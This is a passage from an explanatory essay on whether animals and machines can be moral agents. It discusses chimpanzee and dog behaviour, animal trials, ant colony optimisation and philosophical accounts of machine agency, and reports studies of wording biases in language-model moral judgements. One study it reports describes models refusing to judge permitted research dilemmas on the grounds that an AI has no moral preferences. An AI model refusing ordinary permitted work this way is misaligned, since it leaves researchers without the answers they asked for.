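Most stories about moral animals describe kindness, but if kindness can reflect well on an animal, cruelty should be able to reflect badly on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a killing among wild chimpanzees that the ecologist Carl Safina described. Duane, a former alpha male, used to lead females away from the group so that he could dominate and mate with them. When he tried this with Lola, she offered to mate on the spot, but he wanted her to come with him. After failing several times to make her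 follow, he beat her and threw her from a tree, and she died of her injuries. Safina thinks Duane acted in a frustrated rage, since killing a fertile female makes no sense for a male.

Duane seems to meet at least a modest version of the choice condition. Chimpanzees can restrain their impulses and foresee many of the effects of their actions, and we wouldn't excuse a man who killed a woman in a similar rage. An act done in anger isn't automatically out of control, though nobody knows whether Duane could have stopped himself then.

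Rowlands would say that Duane's motives were bad but that he isn't to blame. On a quality-of-will account, he may have shown ill will, or at least indifference to what happened to Lola, and resentment would be fitting. But only a being capable of concern can be indifferent in the relevant sense, so a falling branch that killed Lola would not have been indifferent to her. Chimpanzees hug the losers of fights, clean each other's wounds and adopt orphans, so Duane was probably capable of some concern. It is much less certain that he meant to kill Lola or had any idea she might die.

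Borchert and Dewey are reluctant to call wild animals blameworthy because they often have no acceptable alternative. A wolf that stopped killing deer might starve. This excuse doesn't cover Duane, who had nothing to gain from Lola's death. If Borchert and Dewey would praise him for rescuing her, they should probably also accept that he was blameworthy for killing her, although they could still say that people have no standing to blame him.

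Some philosophers think that blame requires the ability to have done otherwise and that praise doesn't. Delon notes that this would allow animals to deserve praise but not blame. This view would excuse Duane from blame only if he couldn't have held back, and chimpanzees can often hold back.

So the killing may reflect badly on Duane, but to be answerable for it, he would have to be able to take a complaint about what he did to Lola as a reason why he shouldn't have done it. The closest evidence is a 2015 study by Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues, in which captive chimpanzees looked longer at videos of chimpanzees killing an infant than at videos of adults fighting or of a monkey hunt. They may have regarded the killing as wrong, or it may just have been less familiar. Either way, they were only onlookers, so the study doesn't show how an attacker regards its own attack.

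### Answering to each other

Behdadi thinks philosophers are wrong to begin with an animal's mental abilities. In Behdadi's view, a being is a moral agent if it takes part in a moral responsibility practice, in which individuals hold one another to account. They share norms, react when someone breaks them, and respond to those reactions with something like an excuse or an apology. Young children aren't yet moral agents on this view because other people don't treat them as full participants.

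Behdadi argues that dogs have such a practice, and uses play as the main example. On this account, Zeke's pause is a complaint, Jethro's bow is a reply, and the gentler treatment of puppies resembles the allowances we make for children. Dogs and people also face similar problems of living in groups, so their practices may both serve to limit conflict.

Behdadi answers the objection that dogs can't give reasons by arguing that people often give them without words. If someone shoves you in a cafeteria queue, you may say "ouch" and give them a puzzled look, and they may raise their open hands to show that it was an accident. This is a real exchange of complaint and excuse, but the raised hands count as an excuse because both people know the difference between an accident and a deliberate shove. If one of them didn't understand that difference, the gesture would only calm the other down.

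The new approach still raises the old questions about ability because, according to Behdadi, participants must be able to recognise norms, care about them, understand other individuals' reactions and respond intelligibly. These requirements include much of the comprehension condition. Starting with practices helps researchers know what to observe. They can watch what a dog does after another dog complains, which is easier than finding out whether the dog has the concept of wrong.

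Simoneau-Gilbert describes similar behaviour in chimpanzees. Two captive males, Gordo and Willy B, fought, trying to bite off each other's fingers or toes. The next morning Gordo approached Willy B, panting in a friendly way, and put his fingers and toes in Willy B's mouth. She thinks such reconciliations express expectations about how each ought to treat the other. She also considers a simpler reading, that Gordo was only letting Willy B know he wouldn't bite again. This reading explains the gesture nearly as well, because chimpanzees that depend on each other need to know whether a fight is over.

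Another of her examples is Knuckles, a chimpanzee with cerebral palsy at a Florida sanctuary. The other residents tolerate behaviour from him that breaks their usual expectations. They seem to exempt him, as if they realised that he couldn't know better, but they may only be responding to his physical weakness. It would be more informative if they also made allowances for a strong newcomer that didn't yet know the group's habits.

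Even if dogs are morally answerable to each other, they may not be answerable to us. Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce hold that animals are moral agents only within their own communities. This would explain why it seems absurd for people to judge Duane. Awkwardly, it would also mean that we couldn't give any credit to Binti Jua, a gorilla in an Illinois zoo, for protecting an unconscious boy who had fallen into her enclosure. She cradled him and kept the other gorillas away.

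### Agency by degrees

Simoneau-Gilbert treats moral agency as a group of abilities that a being can have to different degrees, and she doesn't think we should look for a line between moral agents and everyone else. Her main argument is that children gradually acquire both the reflective self-control that Korsgaard requires and the moral understanding that Rowlands requires. Anyone who makes either of them a threshold has to say when a child crosses it, and any particular age seems arbitrary. Allowing degrees avoids this problem. On her view, even newborn babies have a little moral agency, because they become distressed when other people are.

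Her conclusion that some animals are moral agents is less radical than it sounds, because she separates moral agency from responsibility. On her view, a baby can be a moral agent to a slight degree without being responsible for anything. In this report, a moral agent must be answerable, so neither the baby nor a rat that only catches its companion's distress is a moral agent. Her disagreement with Rowlands about such a rat is therefore partly about how to use the term "moral agent".

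Her stronger claim is that social animals can recognise when one animal means to hurt another, and that this ability, together with empathy, lets them detect what makes causing suffering wrong. When another animal hurts them, their anger may express an expectation that it should have behaved better. If so, some animals hold others responsible. But simple frustration also commonly causes anger, and the evidence from reconciliation doesn't clearly distinguish the two kinds of anger.

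The argument from children shows that there is no sharp boundary, but a vague boundary can still separate clear cases. Nobody can say exactly when a child becomes an adult, yet a baby isn't one. Similarly, a six-year-old might be answerable for some things and a rat for nothing, even if no precise age or ability marks the change.

Degrees are more useful for describing what a particular being is responsible for. In an example Simoneau-Gilbert takes from the philosopher Paul Shapiro, a four-year-old is responsible for hitting his sister but not for drawing attention to a disabled stranger in the street, because he can't yet see how that might hurt. A dog might likewise be responsible for biting a playmate too hard but not for eating the neighbours' dinner. To be responsible for the bite, the dog would have to understand what is wrong with it, as the boy understands what is wrong with hitting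 his sister.

### Putting animals on trial

Courts in medieval and early modern Europe tried animals for crimes. In 1457 a court at Savigny in Burgundy sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. People had found her six piglets beside the body with blood on them, but the court spared the piglets because nobody could prove they had joined in. Church courts dealt with pests. According to Edward Payson Evans's 1906 history of the subject, friars in Brazil brought a case in 1713 against ants, probably termites, that were undermining their monastery. The ants' lawyer argued that the ants had occupied the land before the friars.

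Some historians doubt that the people involved in the trials believed the animals were guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the suggestion that the trials were meant to send a message to human beings. Rowlands uses the absurdity of the trials to argue that animals are not moral agents. If they were, he says, they would be responsible for what they do, so we could hold them accountable, and hardly anyone wants to bring back the trials.

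Borchert and Dewey reply that whether someone deserves blame is a separate question from whether anyone should blame them. You may see that a friend's partner treats her badly and still not be entitled to interfere. Simoneau-Gilbert adds that legal responsibility requires more than moral responsibility, including some grasp of the law. A six-year-old can do wrong by hitting her brother, but nobody thinks a court should try her. These replies are convincing against the argument from trials, because the sow's trial would have been absurd even if she had been a moral agent to some degree.

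Another reply concerns the purpose of punishment. Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did. If that implies that we ought to make Duane suffer, perhaps the mistake lies in retributivism rather than in the idea that he did wrong. This reply removes one reason for denying that Duane is a moral agent, but it doesn't give us any reason to think that he is one.

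Rowlands's objection is stronger if we apply it to ordinary blame instead of the courts. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks we should hold a suitably trained dog accountable to some extent for biting a child, because it can reliably follow rules. This ability is a good reason to train dogs and correct them when they bite. But correcting a dog is different from blaming it, unless the dog can connect our disapproval with what it did and see the bite as the problem.

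A dog's guilty look is not evidence that it knows it has broken a rule, although owners often believe it is. In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this belief with 14 dogs. Owners told their dogs not to eat a treat and left the room, and Horowitz sometimes misled the owners about whether the dog had obeyed. Dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat, so the look seems to be a response to the scolding. A dog might still know that it has broken a rule.

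## Machines: from trail-following programs to language models

A computer program can follow a trail as well as an ant can. Engineers have used a version of the ant's rule to plan routes since the 1990s, and hardly anyone thinks the programs are moral agents. Language models are harder to judge, because they can discuss moral questions at length and give reasons for their answers. Philosophers disagree about which requirement for moral agency, if any, a machine necessarily fails to meet. Researchers have begun to test whether a language model's moral judgements depend on what matters in a situation or on the wording of the question.

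### The ant's rule in software

In the early 1990s Marco Dorigo and his colleagues turned trail-following into a way of solving problems, now known as ant colony optimisation. A standard example is finding the shortest round trip that visits every city on a map once. The program works like this:

1. Each simulated ant builds a round trip. It picks each next city at random, but favours links that are short and have a lot of pheromone.
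2. When all the ants have finished, the program removes a fixed fraction of the pheromone from every link.
3. Each ant adds pheromone to the links it used, and adds more if its whole trip was short.
4. The program repeats this many times and keeps the shortest trip.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the update step. For each link:

new pheromone = (1 − ρ) × old pheromone + the sum of Q / L

Here ρ is the fraction of pheromone that evaporates, Q is a constant, and L is the length of an ant's trip. The sum has one term for each ant that used the link. Suppose ρ is 0.5, Q is 100, and a link has 10 units of pheromone. If two ants used it, on trips of 50 and 100 kilometres, the link keeps 5 units and gains 2 + 1, so it ends with 8. An unused link that also started with 10 units ends with 5.

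Unlike the idealised ant, the simulated ant keeps a record of which cities it has visited and how far it has travelled. But it still works by sensing and following pheromone. The pheromone is a number stored for each link between cities, and nothing in the program represents why anyone would want a short trip.

If a delivery firm plans its routes this way, the shortest trip may take its vans past a primary school as the children are leaving. An engineer could add 20 kilometres to the recorded length of that road, and the vans would then usually avoid it. But the program would represent the school only as extra distance.

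Suppose that a clerk at the firm does the calculations by hand. She follows the same rule as the program, but she is a moral agent, because she can notice the school on the map and refuse to send the vans that way. So the program and the idealised ant fail to be moral agents because they can do nothing except follow their rules, not simply because they follow them. Being alive might give an ant feelings, and so make it a moral patient, but it wouldn't by itself enable the ant to understand a complaint. If a machine had all the clerk's abilities, we would need some further reason to deny that it was a moral agent.

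### Moral agents without minds

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a definition that would make some existing programs moral agents. On their account, an agent must be:

- interactive, meaning that it responds to its surroundings and affects them;
- autonomous, meaning that it can act without constant direction from outside;
- adaptable, meaning that experience can change how it responds.

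Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, even if it has no mind. A spam filter that learns from the messages its user deletes would qualify. If it hid an email about a hospital appointment, it would have done something morally bad.

Ethicists have extended moral patiency to animals and even ecosystems, but they still mostly treat only humans as moral agents. Floridi and Sanders want to correct this imbalance by widening the category of moral agents to match, as Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore explain in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025).

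The usual objection is that their definition separates moral agency from responsibility. They accept the separation, since they hold that a program can be accountable as the source of a harm without being responsible for it. They suggest modifying, disconnecting or deleting a harmful program. But we treat a faulty boiler in much the same way, and neither the program nor the boiler can apologize to the patient who missed her appointment. Semler calls such accounts "highly revisionary". Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that the ordinary concept of a moral agent includes being responsible.

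This dispute is partly about a word, and Floridi and Sanders's usage has the advantage that engineers can trace a harm to a program and correct it without first deciding whether the program has a mind. But their definition doesn't fill what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a program causes harm that no person is responsible for. Identifying the program as the source of the harm still leaves the people affected with nobody who can answer for it.

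### Knowing that the act is one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller keep the link between moral agency and responsibility, and ask which of the usual conditions of responsibility a machine could never meet. They see nothing to stop a machine from meeting the control condition, since it could detect that someone is drowning and call for help. One objection is that the machine's designers are the real source of what it does. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that people probably aren't the ultimate source of their own actions either, and that the designers of some programs don't fully control what those programs do.

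The knowledge condition requires an agent to be aware of what it is doing, whether the act is right or wrong, what the consequences will be and what else it could do. Awareness here means having information available for reasoning and guiding behaviour. A driver whose mind is on something else is still aware of nearby cars in this sense. Machines can predict consequences and compare alternatives. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think machines can also represent an act as wrong, because this requires only a function that assigns a moral label to each act in its circumstances.

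That standard is too low for comprehension, because a long table of acts, each marked "right" or "wrong", would meet it. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller consider the objection that machines don't understand what makes wrong acts wrong. They answer that expressing moral meaning is supposed to be like expressing linguistic meaning, and that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already hold an intelligible conversation. Newer models are far more fluent, but a fluent reply to a complaint doesn't show that the system has taken the complaint as a reason.

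They say the real difficulty is the first item, awareness of one's own action. Suppose Marta believes that nobody with COVID-19 should go to the cinema. She takes a test that turns an infected person's nose a different colour. Her nose changes, but bad lighting hides it, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that Marta is doing wrong but not that she herself is. Philosophers call the missing knowledge *de se*, or first-person, knowledge.

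A machine could be in a similar position. Several copies of an AI system might share a log showing that copy 7 deleted a hospital's files. Copy 7 could read this and judge that copy 7 did wrong without realizing that it is copy 7. Giving it a name tag doesn't obviously help, because Marta knows her own name. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller illustrate the point with two robots that know every fact about their room, including that one of them is beeping and the other is talking. Neither can work out from those facts alone which robot it is.

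They leave open whether machines could have first-person knowledge. Some philosophers explain such knowledge by consciousness, and on that view we can't yet say whether a machine could have it. Sebastián explains its basic form by self-maintenance, the way living things preserve the conditions they need to survive. On his view, a machine that maintained itself might qualify, though an ant that feeds and cleans itself seems to have a better claim than a chatbot. Other philosophers deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. If they are right, this reason for excluding machines fails.

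### Goals and values from outside

Formosa and colleagues are much more sceptical about existing systems. In their view, the AI systems of 2025 aren't agents even in the basic sense that a bacterium is. A bacterium adjusts to its surroundings to survive, whereas an AI system pursues objectives its designers specified and can't revise its behaviour beyond what its training allows. They describe ChatGPT as responding mechanically to prompts without learning from experience as it goes.

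The second part of this description fits a chatbot answering a single question better than it fits a system that carries out a long task and changes its plan when something fails. The first part has a more basic problem. Natural selection gave the bacterium its tendency to swim towards food, so if a goal from outside can't be a system's own, the bacterium has no goals of its own either.

Formosa and colleagues could reply that the bacterium has something at stake because it will die if it doesn't find food, whereas nothing happens to a program that fails. The difference is real, but it is hard to see why it matters for answerability, since a man who no longer cares whether he lives can still be to blame for breaking a promise.

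Their account of full autonomy is more relevant to the choice condition. It requires the ability to set one's own goals, a reasonable range of worthwhile options, and the ability to examine and change one's values. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because people imposed the systems' values through training and the systems can't criticise those values. They add that a language model can produce the words "I respect myself" without having self-respect.

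Formosa and colleagues don't rule out moral agency in future machines. Following James Moor, they distinguish several levels, which they illustrate with toasters. One toaster burns people. Another has a warning light because its designer wanted to prevent burns. A third would turn on its light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people. Even the third toaster does too little to count as a moral agent, but a machine that could weigh moral considerations across many unfamiliar cases might be one to a limited extent. They think the best prospect is a hybrid that combines explicit moral principles with learning from examples.

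Gudmunsen agrees that existing machines fall short, but gives a different explanation. On this account, a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous. Artificial agents can meet either condition, but normally not both. The main example is an imaginary Moral Decision Machine, which stores many human moral decisions and applies them to new situations. Gudmunsen thinks this machine could respond to moral reasons just as people do, but that it wouldn't be autonomous, because it always defers to the people whose decisions it stores.

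Children begin by relying on what adults tell them, so deference alone doesn't seem to be the problem. The girl who takes her aunt's word about the diary may later judge similar cases for herself, and may eventually correct her aunt. The Moral Decision Machine could perhaps judge similar cases, but it could never find a mistake in its stored decisions, because it has nothing else to check them against. Language models also learn from human writing and ratings, so whether Gudmunsen's objection applies to them depends on whether they can do more than reproduce the judgements they learned from.

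A second difficulty is that machines are designed. Gudmunsen holds that an agent isn't autonomous if another agent is the causal source of its actions, a condition from the debate about manipulation. Many designed machines don't meet this condition, but a machine could if something other than an agent, such as an evolutionary process, shaped its behaviour. Gudmunsen therefore proposes evolving artificial moral agents in simulated worlds. Simple social responses might evolve fairly easily there, but moral concepts have evolved only once on Earth, in humans. If engineers added those concepts by hand, they might undermine the autonomy that evolution was supposed to provide.

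This condition makes too much depend on a machine's history. Two machines could have the same abilities even if engineers built one and the other evolved. If each could understand a complaint, reject a bad one and change its mind, it would be odd to hold only the evolved machine answerable.

### Changing the question but not the dilemma

These arguments depend partly on what machines respond to. For language models, the simplest test is to reword a moral question and see whether the answer changes.

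Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that wording had a large effect. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to language models, which the preprint identifies as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing over acting.

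In their second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues varied the question so that the same physical action was sometimes the "yes" answer and sometimes the "no" answer. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" with either wording, and the people didn't. This bias is harder to defend than a preference for inaction, which could be a moral view, since many people think that killing is worse than letting die. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to keep a patient on a ventilator. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked if she should keep the machine on and when asked if she should switch it off, and those answers can't both reflect a judgement about the patient.

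In April 2025 Oh and Demberg reported in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people did not hold, because those studies had not controlled for how they presented the options.

The most detailed test so far, Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (July 2026), ran about 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed partly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. The main analysis used 18 of the 20 dilemmas. Each dilemma offered a choice between following a moral rule and serving the greater good by breaking the rule or harming someone.

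Huang's method compares two forms of the same question. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the greater good when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

If a model's answers favour the greater good 30% of the time in the first form of the question and 90% in the second, its stance is 0.2, slightly in favour. Its bias is −0.6, a strong tendency to answer "no". A model whose answers did not depend on the form of the question would have a bias of zero, whatever its stance.

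A model may lean towards "no" because it is biased towards the word itself or towards whichever answer is listed last. Huang separated these biases by changing the order of the answers. Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B then revealed a further bias towards affirming whatever the question proposes. A model with this bias leans towards approving when asked if it approves and towards opposing when asked if it opposes.

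| Model | Overall yes/no bias | Part due to the word | Tendency to affirm, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Every configuration showed at least one bias. Luna had the largest tendency to affirm, although it would pass an ordinary test that only reverses the question. Extra reasoning changed the biases but did not generally remove them. All the biases were small in Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting, but the figures for the two Claude models are based on fewer usable answers than Huang had planned.

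Despite these biases, the models gave fairly stable ratings when Huang asked them to rate each option in the dilemmas, using 24 combinations of scale and wording. The models also stated their decisions in their own words, and a second model classified these statements. The classifications matched the ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87. So a yes/no answer can be a poor guide to a judgement that the same model expresses quite consistently in other ways.

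Still, Huang changed only the question and the form of the answer, not the story. A model could give the same rating under every wording by responding to a striking word in the story, just as the harvester ants responded consistently to the chemicals on a corpse. Consistency across wordings is therefore necessary but not sufficient for following the morally relevant features.

### Finding what matters in a story

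Researchers have to vary the story to test comprehension more directly. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that existing tests rely too heavily on scenarios that already highlight their moral features. A standard dilemma about a runaway trolley includes almost nothing except the lives at stake, so it can't show whether a model can pick out what matters.

A study reported in June 2025 compared six leading models with ordinary people and with professional philosophers. On familiar scenarios, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. On new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did worse. Picking out those facts is close to Himma's third ability, seeing which facts make a rule relevant. The models are now more than a year old, so the result is limited evidence of what the newest ones can do, but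 it shows that a high score on familiar dilemmas can hide a weakness.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026 by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, addresses the same concern by distinguishing moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Kant's self-interested grocer performs well, but his honesty may not last if cheating becomes profitable. Similarly, a model that gives good answers for the wrong reasons may fail when circumstances change. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, gives the example of relying on a model to decide how to allocate organ transplants.

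Haas and her co-authors recommend combining tests that look for evidence of competence with adversarial tests that try to expose its absence. They also point out that moral decisions depend on many considerations that vary with context, and that people in different societies disagree about morality. A single answer key is therefore not enough. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar emphasise in *Beyond Verdicts* that only comparing a model's verdicts with people's may not test the model's reasoning at all.

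### What an answer can show

A wrong or unstable answer is often easier to interpret than a right one. If a model's verdict reverses when only the labels change, the labels are influencing it. But the reversal doesn't show that the model only ever responds to labels, since people also give different answers when a question is reworded.

A language model could appear to demonstrate in writing all six of the abilities in Hills's account of moral understanding. If a schoolgirl explains why reading her sister's messages is wrong, this is good evidence that she understands, because she is unlikely to have read dozens of similar explanations. A language model may well have read them, so its explanation is weaker evidence. The evidence is better if the case is unlike anything in the model's training, but researchers often can't tell whether it is.

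Models' statements about themselves are even weaker evidence. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a study from January 2026, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes declined to judge a dilemma on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then asked them to choose an option and used the answers. Neither the refusals nor the later choices showed whether the models had moral preferences.

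Researchers could adapt Wilson and colleagues' test on harvester ants for language models by separating the usual signs of harm from harm itself. One text could be full of blood and screaming but describe a rehearsal of *Macbeth*. Another could be a polite memo about switching off the heating in a building where elderly tenants live. A model that responded to the morally relevant features would object only to the memo. Researchers could then add that the tenants had moved out the week before and see whether the model still objected.

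Researchers can also test how a model responds to complaints. An apology is weak evidence that the model takes a complaint as a reason, because a system that gives in to every objection would apologise too. A being that can take a complaint as a reason should also be able to reject a bad one. So researchers should object to some of the model's verdicts on good grounds and to others on bad grounds, such as the colour of the tenants' front door, and count how often it changes its answer in each case. If a model reliably distinguished the two in unfamiliar cases, it would be doing something the idealised ant, the thermostat and the route-planning program can't do.

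That would be good evidence of judgement and some evidence of understanding, but it wouldn't show whether the model has concern, since a psychopath might pass the same test. Output also can't show whether the model is conscious, so if moral agency requires consciousness, no test of this kind could be enough.

### Whether a moral agent must be conscious

Himma's argument that both conditions presuppose consciousness goes roughly like this:

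1. To choose freely, a being must be able to deliberate about what to do.
2. To know right from wrong, it must understand moral concepts and principles.
3. Only a conscious being can deliberate or understand.
4. So only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

Semler argues that the third premise is false. It seems natural because we are often conscious of deliberating, and it is hard to imagine understanding cruelty without any idea of what pain is like. She is discussing phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning information is available to it for reasoning and memory, but a being could have this without feeling anything. She considers in turn the four capacities she thinks moral agency requires.

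The first is action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that these needn't involve any feeling. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her.

The second is having moral concepts. Pain is the hardest case, since a being that had never felt anything wouldn't know what pain feels like. But Semler points out that we also think about pain from the outside whenever we think about someone else's. Such a being could still know that others want to avoid pain, that pain affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this would be enough for it to know its duties.

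The third is responding to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. He needs to notice the risk, count it against the quick route and change his route because of it. Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must also feel moved by such reasons. Semler replies that people sometimes decide well without this feeling, and sometimes have to resist their feelings to do the right thing.

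Semler thinks her case is least certain for the fourth capacity, moral understanding. None of Hills's six abilities obviously requires feeling, and we understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we can't imagine being one. But everyone who understands this has felt something, and Véliz argues that some experience of pleasure and pain is necessary, even if it isn't the particular experience in question. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that one could exist is partly speculative.

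Semler asks us to imagine a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. The zombie hurts someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. Someone who agrees with Himma will say that the zombie only seems to explain what was wrong, because real understanding includes feeling. So the example won't persuade anyone who accepts the third premise. But it is fair to ask them what feeling adds if the zombie can already follow every complaint and recognise every good reason.

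Gudmunsen also rejects the consciousness requirement, because people competently judge whether others are moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious. This argument works poorly for other people, since we have excellent reason to believe they are conscious, so Gudmunsen applies it to non-humans, whose consciousness is often much less certain. But even there, people can use a concept competently without being able to check all its conditions, just as jewellers for centuries could usually recognise gold without knowing about atomic numbers.

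Himma's third premise is easier to defend for understanding than for deliberation. Weighing options seems to be a matter of how a being uses information, whereas Véliz could be right that a being that had never felt anything would miss the point of the rule against cruelty. But if that being could recognise unfamiliar kinds of cruelty, explain what was wrong with them and stop committing them when someone objected, it could do everything that answering for its acts requires. Semler's conclusion is therefore plausible, although no existing machine clearly has all these abilities.

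Consciousness is more likely to be necessary for being a moral subject or a moral patient than for being a moral agent. On Rowlands's account, moral subjects act from emotions, so a machine that felt nothing presumably couldn't be one, even if it could be a moral agent. The reverse is true of a rat that is upset by its companion's distress but can't understand a complaint. And if only conscious beings have interests that matter morally, as Formosa and colleagues suggest, we would have no duties to such a machine, even though it would have duties to us. Floridi and Sanders, however, thought it "utterly unrealistic" that a moral agent might not also be a moral patient. If a machine that felt nothing did wrong, we could reasonably demand an explanation and a change in its behaviour, but there would be no point in trying to make it suffer.
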